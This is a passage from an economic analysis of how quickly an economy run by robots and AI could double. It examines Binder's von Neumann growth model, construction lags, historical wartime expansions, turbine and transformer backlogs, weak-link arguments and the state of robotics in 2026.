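They check the result by estimating how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do about $240,000 of work a year. It might cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that price spreads the cost of the robot factory over perhaps ten years of production. For the number of robots to double in one year, new factories would also have to pay for themselves in one year, so the factory's share of each robot's cost would rise tenfold. Allowing for this and for the expense of hurried construction, they get one to two years, which cheap AI engineering might reduce to one. They trust this method less, and their appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades."

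The manufacturing figures also leave out much of what factories depend on, such as power stations, mines and roads. These belong to other industries, some of which need far more capital per dollar of output. Much of what manufacturers make, such as food and medicine, cannot be used as capital. Binder's model deals with both problems by including the whole supply chain. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Binder and a colleague suggested the capital approach to Davidson and Hadshar.

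### The von Neumann growth rate

Binder's data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together, using a given set of production methods, when all output goes back into production. This is called the von Neumann growth rate.

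Suppose an economy has 200 identical machines, which never wear out. A machine in a steelworks makes two tons of steel a year. A machine in a workshop uses two tons of steel a year to make one new machine. If half the machines work in each place, the steelworks make 200 tons of steel and the workshops turn it into 100 new machines, so the stock grows 50 percent a year. If 150 machines work in steelworks and 50 in workshops, the workshops make 50 new machines, 200 tons of steel go unused, and growth falls to 25 percent. The von Neumann rate is the highest growth rate that any mix allows, which here is 50 percent.

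With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping takes one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists how much each industry produces. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out capital. B lists the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital required to grow at rate g. Households and exports do not appear, because nothing leaves the system. The von Neumann rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

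*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind Binder's essay, solves this equation for 398 American industries in 2017. It counts $27 trillion of private plant and $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities. It then adds two industries, one making robots and one running data centers, to do the work that people do now. A robot body costs $30,000 in the model and replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. A server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data center, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be 100 times too high or too low.

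The fastest-growing mix of industries is very different from that of the American economy. Construction makes up 19.5 percent of output instead of 4.7 percent, machinery 17.1 percent instead of 1.1 percent, and primary metals 6.7 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Robots make up only 1.4 percent and data centers 0.5 percent, so the economy reproduces itself mostly by building ordinary industrial plant.

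| What the calculation includes | Current operating hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | All 168 hours of the week | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing at a cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier resources | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 year |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
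| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

*Continuous growth rates per year. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.*

The round-the-clock column is based on a Census Bureau survey in which manufacturers estimate how much they could produce in a national emergency. Binder expects a machine economy to fall between that column and the next, because robots could change tools and repair machines faster than people do.

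To account for costlier resources, the model doubles the capital that mines and wells need. The doubling is meant to cover both poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels, but it may be too small to cover the switch. In a separate calculation, running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.45 before any construction lag is included.

The results are not peculiar to the United States. In a less detailed dataset, the rates with free labor and current operating hours range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France across 16 rich countries, and the American rate is 0.54. Britain and Ireland have higher rates, which Binder attributes to faulty or misleading data. The dataset omits China, which has the most relevant recent record.

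### How much people consume

The last row of the table depends more on human choices than on engineering. Economists usually model saving with two numbers: the rate at which people discount the future, and how quickly additional goods lose value to people as they get richer. A discount rate of 10 percent a year and a value of 1.5 for the second number reproduce Binder's result, because (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 is about 0.33. Published estimates of the second number run from about 1 to 2, which would give doubling times from 1.4 to 2.8 years at the same discount rate.

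Binder's August essay gives a simpler and more optimistic example, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. Its continuous growth rate is 0.42 per year, and would be about 0.83 if it reinvested everything. Because this is well above 0.59, the example must leave out some of the delays and extra costs or assume longer operating hours.

Binder expects competition to keep consumption low. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.80 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first is twice as large as the second after two years. The argument is plausible for rivals who fear each other. But in the fastest-growing East Asian economies, which also had strong reasons to catch up, investment peaked at just under half of output.

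### How delays reduce growth

A plant that opens today consists of materials that the economy produced some time ago, when it was smaller. The faster the economy grows, the smaller it was then, and the fewer new plants there are relative to its present size. If capital could grow at rate a with no delay, and new plant takes L years to start work, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a·exp(−gL)

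Since g appears on both sides, the equation can be solved by guessing a value and correcting it. With a = 0.79 and a lag of one year, a guess of 0.6 gives 0.79 × exp(−0.6) = 0.43, which is lower than the guess. A guess of 0.45 gives 0.50, which is higher than the guess. The two sides are equal at about 0.49.

| Lag | Growth rate when a = 0.79 | Doubling time | Growth rate when a = 1.58 | Doubling time |
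|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.58 | 0.4 years |
| 0.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.97 | 0.7 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 0.75 | 0.9 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 0.54 | 1.3 years |

In the right-hand columns, the same plant produces twice as much. This doubles growth if there is no lag but raises it by less than half if there is a two-year lag, so faster construction becomes more valuable as machines become more productive.

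The lag in this formula is the average time between when builders use materials and when the plant opens. Builders use materials gradually, so the lag is roughly half the construction time. A one-year lag therefore corresponds to about two years of building, close to the average for large American manufacturing projects. The formula assumes that a new plant reaches full output at once, so a slow ramp-up would lengthen the lag.

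Binder's full model assumes a lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder mistakes the 168 days of Tesla's grid connection in Shanghai for the factory's construction time, but the error matters little. With lags of a year for buildings and three months for equipment, the model's growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.57, before allowing for costlier resources. Delays of this size slow a machine economy considerably, but it still doubles in well under two years.

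### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries. An actual economy would start out unbalanced, with too many restaurants and offices and too few machine shops, like the example in which most of the 200 machines are in the steelworks.

To see how long the change would take, Binder models the American economy as 71 industries and lets a planner choose where to invest, while people keep consuming at least as much as they do now. Machinery and metals double within months because they start as small industries that can draw on all the others. Electricity takes about four years to double, partly because it needs so much capital, then doubles again in two more.

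Doubling times depend on how much output is invested and how long construction takes. With half of output invested and an average lag of half a year, the first doubling of utilities (mainly electricity) takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. With 30 percent invested and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Investing more than about 70 percent hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods cannot absorb it faster. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

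The first doubling is not far outside the historical record. China's electricity output doubled in about five years after 2002, while the country relied on human workers and its consumption rose rapidly. The second doubling would be more than twice as fast as that. The clearest break with history would therefore come several years into the transition, once the new machinery plants had started supplying one another.

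### Why older methods would allow faster growth

The calculations so far use the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy where labor is expensive. Binder argues that changing these methods would speed up growth considerably. A machine economy would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. It could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because there is little use in designing a machine to last 30 years if the economy will outgrow it in five.

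Some of the best production methods for an economy without human labor might be old ones. Binder calculated the von Neumann rate for several years going back to 1947, treating labor as free, and found that it had fallen by more than half by 2017. American companies spent those decades replacing workers with machines. A steel mill in 1947 might have employed fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needed less capital per ton of steel. If robots make labor cheap, the older kind of mill can produce output worth as much as its own capital sooner.

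For each of 97 products that have changed little enough to compare, Binder's model uses the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. It can't use 1947 methods for everything because there were no industrial robots or AI chips then. An industry that uses a 1972 aluminum smelter must also use the construction and legal services of 1972. Much of heavy industry ends up with the oldest methods. The growth rate is 1.12 a year, a doubling time of about seven months, even with construction lags, if old methods are allowed only for products that can be compared in physical units, such as tons, and capital that exists only for human workers is left out. Adding less certain comparisons and cheaper equipment raises the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

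The lower figure is more believable. The savings from cheaper equipment depend on Claude's estimates of how far engineers could simplify each kind of machine, and no data support those estimates. None of these faster rates accounts for consumption or costlier resources.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that the productivity of capital at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labor. This can be true even if capital as a whole has become less productive. Each machine does its job better than its predecessor did, but machines now do many jobs that people used to do, so a factory needs more of them.

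### Why no economy has grown this fast

If the von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947, it must have been above 1.2 a year then, enough to double the economy in under seven months. American manufacturing capital grew by only 6.75 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, and total output rose by only 18.9 percent in the best year of the war. The production methods of the time allowed much faster growth in theory, but each new plant needed workers, and more of them than modern methods require.

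No source measures how much of this gap comes from scarce labor. A rough estimate can start from the example country used earlier to explain capital growth, which invests 45 percent of its output and resembles China during its fastest growth.

| Economy | Growth rate of capital | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Invests 45 percent of output | 0.13 | – |
| Consumes nothing | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Also makes only what growth requires, with robots as workers | 0.56 | 0.21 |
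| Also runs its plant round the clock | 0.79 | 0.23 |

*The first two rows follow from the example country's capital-output ratio of 2.5, and the last two are Binder's rates.*

By this calculation, consumption, the mix of industries and operating hours each explain about a third of the gap between the fastest national growth and Binder's 0.79. These shares are approximate because the calculation combines a hypothetical economy with American data and because they depend on the order of the steps.

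Scarce labor helps explain the other three items on the list, so it is not listed separately. People consume most of what they make partly because there would be nobody to run additional machines. Moving most of the workforce into machine shops would leave too few people to farm, and a night shift needs a second set of workers. Robots would make all three changes possible, but not automatic. A country with plenty of robots could still choose to consume most of its output, and it would then grow at closer to historical rates. The Soviet Union had surplus labor in 1928, and its capital still took eight years to double.

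### Objections and replies

An input-output table records average costs at the current scale of production, so it cannot show how costs would change if machinery rose from 1 percent of the economy to 17 percent. The best sites and suppliers might already be in use, so the next machine shop could cost more than the last. Binder replies that larger production runs usually lower costs, and that old methods designed around human wages leave plenty of room for savings. This reply is reasonable for most manufactured goods, whose costs have tended to fall with experience.

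The model is more sensitive to the cost of robots and chips than Binder's essay implies. Binder writes that a tenfold rise in this cost would not affect growth significantly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the same change lowers the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from less than eleven months to a year and a half. Growth would still be extraordinary, but the first robots and AI systems to replace human workers could easily cost ten times as much as the model assumes.

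Using dollars to stand for physical goods creates a different problem. The price of steel doesn't matter if each industry sells one product at one price, but industries sell many products. The precision gears that limit humanoid production are counted in a much larger category of machinery, so a model that uses only the category treats every machine maker as able to supply them. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough to follow the underlying tons and kilowatt-hours, and notes that Leontief used them in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That success is weak evidence here, because the economy of 1950 resembled that of 1945 far more than a machine economy would resemble ours.

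The planner in the transition model also makes no mistakes. It never orders steel for a factory that lacks motors, as American officials did in 1942, or builds furnaces that make useless iron, as China did in 1958. Such waste would slow growth, but only an enormous amount would stop it. If 8 percent of capital wears out each year and a tenth of all new plant is useless, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.70 a year. If half of new plant were useless, the economy would still double in about two years. Coordination failures are more dangerous in the early years, when shortages of a few products can delay everything else.

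Binder's calculation depends most on the assumption that AI systems can run any machine a person can run. Binder says today's systems are not close to this, but argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that physical work requires, and that the hardware has existed for decades. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks.

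These examples are good evidence that clumsy hands can do skilled work under intelligent control, but weaker evidence about how fast they can do it. In the model, each robot works at a human pace around the clock. If robots worked at half that pace, the modeled economy would need twice as many, which it could supply because robots are such a small part of its output.

Tasks that robots cannot do at all, the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model, would matter more. Even if workers freed from other tasks did them, as Binder suggests, this would allow only a few more doublings. After that, the calculation holds only if machines can also do the remaining tasks.

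## Which limits robotic labor would remove

Robots could have sped up a past expansion only if it was short of workers, or of something that more workers could have made in time. The Soviet Union in 1928, the United States in 1940 and China in 1958 all had people to spare, yet each ran into serious shortages within a few years. These cases are the best historical test of what a sudden supply of robots would do, but people can interpret them in two very different ways.

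### Spare workers and skilled workers

One reading is that labor was not the limit. In 1940 more than eight million Americans were unemployed while toolmakers had about a year of unfilled orders. The Soviet Union doubled its industrial workforce in four years and got much less than double the output. China moved some 40 million people off its farms, and half the iron from its small furnaces was useless for making steel. On this reading, extra robots might also stand idle for lack of machines, metal and electricity.

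The other reading is that these countries lacked workers with the right skills. An unemployed salesman could not build a lathe, and a peasant could not judge a furnace by its sound and color without a long apprenticeship. Soviet output per worker fell while millions of recruits were learning factory work, then rose strongly under the second five-year plan. Robots might not each need this training. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that developers can train an AI system once, pick the best version and make as many copies as their computers can run.

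The cost of machines may also come largely from the skilled labor used to make them. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who works with AI, gives the example of MRI scanners, which often cost more than $1 million. Much of that pays for specialized equipment to make the magnet, and the firms that build this equipment spread a lot of skilled work over very few units.

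Suppose wages make up half the price of a machine, parts and equipment make up the other half, and the same split holds for everything in its supply chain. Wages then account for three-quarters of the machine's price if we include those paid by its maker's suppliers, and seven-eighths if we also include those paid by the suppliers' own suppliers. On this view, the shortage of machine tools in 1940 resulted largely from an earlier shortage of machinists.

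Labor explains the cost of machines better than the time it takes to build them. A large iron casting has to cool in its mold, however cheap the foundry workers are. Most American toolmakers also chose not to expand much in 1940, and having more machinists would not have changed that decision. Lack of skill was a bigger constraint in the Soviet Union and China, although the Soviet Union was also short of foreign exchange and building materials, and China also suffered from food shortages and false harvest reports.

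Countries rarely have many spare skilled workers except in a slump, when machines are idle too. Growth during a recovery also depends on customers returning, so it doesn't clearly show how fast industry can expand when skilled workers are plentiful.

### Limit by limit

| Limit | Was it a labor shortage in another form? | What robots would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled labor | Yes | Every robot could have the same skills | Tasks that robots cannot do |
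| Food and consumption | Mostly | Robots need electricity instead of food | People's wish to consume |
| Machine tools | Partly | Existing tools could run all night | New tools still come from existing ones |
| Materials and mines | Partly | Faster drilling, digging and building | Permits, poorer ores, slow first years |
| Construction time | Partly | Every site could have a night crew | Hardening, testing, late equipment |
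| Power | Partly | More hands to make and install equipment | A great deal of capital per unit of power |
| Demand | No | Little directly | Owners have to want more machines |
| Planning and politics | No | Faster calculation and tracking | False reports, regulation, rivalry |

Robots would at first ease a shortage of machine tools. At the end of 1942, American aircraft plants were using their capital at 52 percent of its round-the-clock potential, so robots working every shift could have nearly doubled the output of the same machines. After that one-time gain, the supply of machine tools would still be limited by how many new ones the existing tools can make each year, whoever operates them.

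Robot crews could work day and night on every construction site, while human crews can do so on only a few urgent ones. Concrete would still need time to harden.

Demand can also limit growth. American munitions output stopped growing in late 1943 and Chinese cement output in 2014 because customers had enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would get there in under four years. New products would add to demand. Beyond that, growth would continue only if the machines' owners wanted more machines for another reason, such as competition with a rival country.

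AI might have prevented some of the planning failures, such as steel going to the wrong American shipyards. China's false harvest reports would have been harder to prevent, because local officials had reasons to lie.

A reader commenting on Davidson and MacAskill's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* notes that prices both help an economy calculate what to make and draw out information people would otherwise keep to themselves, such as the lowest wage they would accept. The commenter expects a very capable AI to do the calculation without prices but doubts it could get the private information. This difficulty would mostly disappear if one system, or several with the same goals, ran everything. In a machine economy divided among firms and governments, owners could still exaggerate what they needed, much as American officials gave almost every order top priority.

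### How long new mines take

New mines take longer than anything else on the list. S&P Global calculated in 2023 that 127 mines took an average of 15.7 years from discovery to production. Most of this time goes to exploration, studies, permits and raising money, while construction usually takes a few years. Owners also leave known deposits undeveloped when prices are low. The average therefore measures how long mines take when few people are in a hurry, and the physical minimum is probably much shorter.

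Robots could drill many test holes at once and build the mine and its railway sooner. They would do less to speed up environmental surveys that follow a site through the seasons, or negotiations with the people who live there.

Binder argues that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. If mining became ten times as expensive, the total cost of output would rise by about 9 percent. Delay is a separate problem. If an economy doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, builders have to start mines today for an economy eight times as large as the current one. An economy that had been growing at that pace for years could do this, because mining is such a small part of it. But at the start of the boom, nobody would have begun those mines, so metals could run short for several years even though there are plenty in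 the ground.

Expanding existing mines and melting down scrap would shorten the gap. China's iron ore imports rose almost ninefold between 2000 and 2010, so miners can increase supply quickly when buyers pay well.

Binder expects only oil to run short, once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but their effect on the climate would limit how much people could burn, and switching to solar power would slow growth.

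### Waiting for power equipment

Power already limits AI data centers, and makers of gas turbines have years of orders to fill. By July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy, with a backlog of nearly 70 GW, booked 15 GW of orders in a single quarter and quoted lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines on order (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). Together the three backlogs come to about 220 GW.

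Most of a customer's wait is time in the queue. Suppose a factory finishes 20 turbines a year, each turbine takes a year to build, and 100 orders are ahead of a new customer. The customer waits a little over five years. If the factory doubles its output, the wait falls to about two and a half years, although each turbine still takes a year to build.

GE Vernova had planned to be making about 20 GW of turbines a year by mid-2026. At that rate, its backlog would take almost six years to fill. When demand was weaker in the 2010s, buyers could typically get a large turbine within two years.

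The split between manufacturing time and queueing is clearer for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. The US Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2012) found that in 2010 American makers delivered a large transformer 5 to 12 months after the order, and foreign makers took 6 to 16. According to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, the average wait by mid-2025 was 128 weeks, or about 29 months. If making a transformer takes no longer than it did in 2010, at least 13 of those months are spent in the queue.

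A queue means that orders have outrun production, but how fast production could grow depends on how quickly manufacturers expand. So far they have been cautious. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030, or roughly 10 percent a year, a rate that would double it in about seven years. By comparison, Chinese firms expanded their polysilicon capacity nearly sevenfold in four years.

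Turbine makers are cautious partly because they expanded for an American boom around 2000 and orders then collapsed. They now seem more confident. Siemens Energy's executives say high demand could last through 2035, and the company's total backlog, including other equipment, has reached €164 billion (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Mitsubishi plans to double its manufacturing capacity. The shortage is also drawing the Italian firm Ansaldo Energia back to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

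A shortage of skilled labor partly limits the production of large transformers, because trained workers still wind the coils partly by hand. Robots could help with this work. Few mills make the special steel for transformer cores, and few foundries cast the most demanding turbine blades. Robots could help build more of these mills and foundries, after the usual delays.

### Weak links and slow acceleration

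Jones and Tonetti make the most developed argument that growth would speed up only slowly. In their model every task is essential, and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. If a factory has unlimited steel but only one person who can wire its machines, the wiring limits its output.

By the paper's measure, machines did 81 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023. Machines take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate that would halve those tasks in 41 years. In the model, automation can speed up over time because it produces ideas that lead to further automation. Even so, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the March 2026 version of the paper, income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration, down from 19 percent in an earlier version.

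If every kind of machine improves as fast as computers have, the equations give growth of more than 6 percent a year by 2030 and close to 10 percent by 2040. They give infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

A simpler calculation shows how much the gain from automation depends on what happens to the workers whom machines replace. Suppose machines can do some tasks in unlimited quantity. Jones and Tonetti first calculate the gain if everyone else carries on as before. The last column shows the gain if all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume.

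| Share of the economy that machines take over | Output if nothing else changes | Output if freed workers and equipment move |
|---|---|---|
| One-third (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 95 percent | 3.6 times | 72 times |

*Both columns use Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution, 0.3. This number measures how easily one task can replace another, and below 1 every task is essential.*

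In the top row, even unlimited cognitive work by AI software less than doubles output while people still do the physical work. The bottom row supports Binder's argument that freed workers could keep growth going for several doublings. Jones and Tonetti's full model also lets workers move, but growth in it is still slow because machines only gradually take over the tasks that people still do.

Their estimate of that pace is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT's research tool to judge how far each task on a long list had been automated in past years. If the true pace was half what they estimated, their figure for how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. This weakens the historical extrapolation, but slower automation in the past gives little reason to expect faster growth in the future.

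The model also fixes investment at 20 percent of output. With a starting capital-output ratio of 2.5 and 5 percent depreciation, its capital initially grows by 3 percent a year. Binder's fastest-growing economy reinvests everything. The two would therefore give different estimates of how fast growth could be even if both assumed that machines could do every task.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that weak links stop mattering in this way once none of them is human labor. Factories can make more of a scarce machine but not more electricians. The post predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, with energy among the remaining limits. The 2030 date depends on the claim that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones,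 which is plausible but far from established.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds two gaps in the model. It treats new ideas as improving all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real researchers would concentrate on whichever task was holding up production. It also has no digital workers whose number can grow through investment. Coey admits that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

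In a simple model of digital workers by Erdil and Besiroglu, the economy grows more than 30 percent a year if it invests a fifth of its output and an AI system that replaces one worker costs $15,000. This price covers computing but not a robot body. Adding a $30,000 body for each worker, the price Binder uses, raises the required investment rate to about 43 percent, close to the highest East Asian rates. If each robot replaces four people, as Binder assumes, the required rate is about 27 percent.

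Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will not come until machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. The examples in Jones's paper with Tonetti are caring for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Only the wiring, and perhaps the negotiating, has much to do with making machines, and a new factory is easier to wire than an old building. A machine economy could leave the rest to people. Its weak links would be less familiar jobs, such as finding out why a chip plant's yield has dropped or repairing a pump in a cramped space.

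### Regulation, land and energy

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises at least 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year, a pace that would double output in 2.6 years. They think this is about as likely as not this century if AI that can do most human work arrives. They consider nine objections and judge none likely to prevent it.

Regulation is one limit. Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, or require people to supervise them in hospitals and courts. Because the economic and military rewards of AI are so large, Erdil and Besiroglu expect such controls to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints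 anyway, and Britain had repealed these laws by the 1840s.

Binder makes a similar argument about competition. If one American state bans the robots, the factories go to the state next door. If one country allows them two years before another and its economy doubles every year, it ends up with four times the other's production.

These are good reasons to doubt that a ban would last everywhere, but regulation can slow growth without banning anything. People can smuggle a blueprint across a border, but a steelworks needs land, power lines and permits wherever it is built. New American chip plants took about 250 days longer to build in the 2010s than in the 1990s, despite strong demand for chips. A machine economy that had to wait two years for each permit could still grow unusually fast, but it could not double every year from the start.

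Another objection is that land or energy could run out. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Land is the tighter limit, but it would still allow output to grow more than 50-fold with no improvement in efficiency. They round this to a hundredfold and conclude that growth could be explosive if full automation took 20 years or less. Steady hundredfold growth over 20 years is only 26 percent a year, which falls short of their own definition of explosive growth. To meet it, the growth would have to happen in under 18 years.

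They also make a purely historical estimate. Growth has sped up roughly 30-fold since the farming era and met one major bottleneck, when population stopped keeping pace with output. From this they calculate a 40 percent chance of meeting another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. Because this figure rests on a single bottleneck, it is weak evidence that the risk is either high or low. After looking at specific resources, they put the risk substantially lower.

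Physical capital might also be slow to build. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China's economy has grown by about 15 percent in its best years, so explosive growth of 30 percent needs only twice that rate, with AI to help. This defense is reasonable for 30 percent growth, but a one-year doubling requires more than six times the Chinese rate, so it depends on the much stronger assumptions about reinvestment and operating hours in Binder's model.

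Erdil and Besiroglu treat slow progress in general-purpose robotics as one of the more compelling objections. They answer that automating the last tasks is worth the most, because automating each one removes a bottleneck for everything else. A steady pace of automation would therefore produce slow growth for years and very fast growth near the end.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots can now do some factory work under AI control. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A year earlier, the American firm Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. Both jobs involve moving known parts between known places.

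General-purpose language models are less reliable at controlling a robot body. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The success rate could be lower on real robots, because simulation leaves out worn parts and slippery floors, but it could be higher with a body designed for these models.

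How much labor a 96 percent success rate saves depends on how long people take to fix the failures. If fixing a failure takes as long as the task normally does, people still do 4 percent of the original work, and the same staff could support 25 times the output. If it takes five times as long, people do 20 percent of the work and can support only five times the output. The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps in a job. A robot that completes each of 20 steps with 96 percent reliability, and cannot correct its own mistakes, finishes the whole job only 44 percent of the time.

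Conventional industrial robots already help build machines. Factories installed 542,000 of them in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, mostly to repeat programmed movements such as welding and lifting. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has for decades used its own robots to make parts for new ones, though people still do much of the final assembly and maintenance.

Construction is further behind. It also matters more to a machine economy than packing parts does, because it makes up nearly a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries. Robots on building sites mark out floor plans, tie reinforcing bars and drive piles for solar farms. Each machine does one repetitive job, while people prepare the site, connect pipes and cables, and deal with whatever does not fit.
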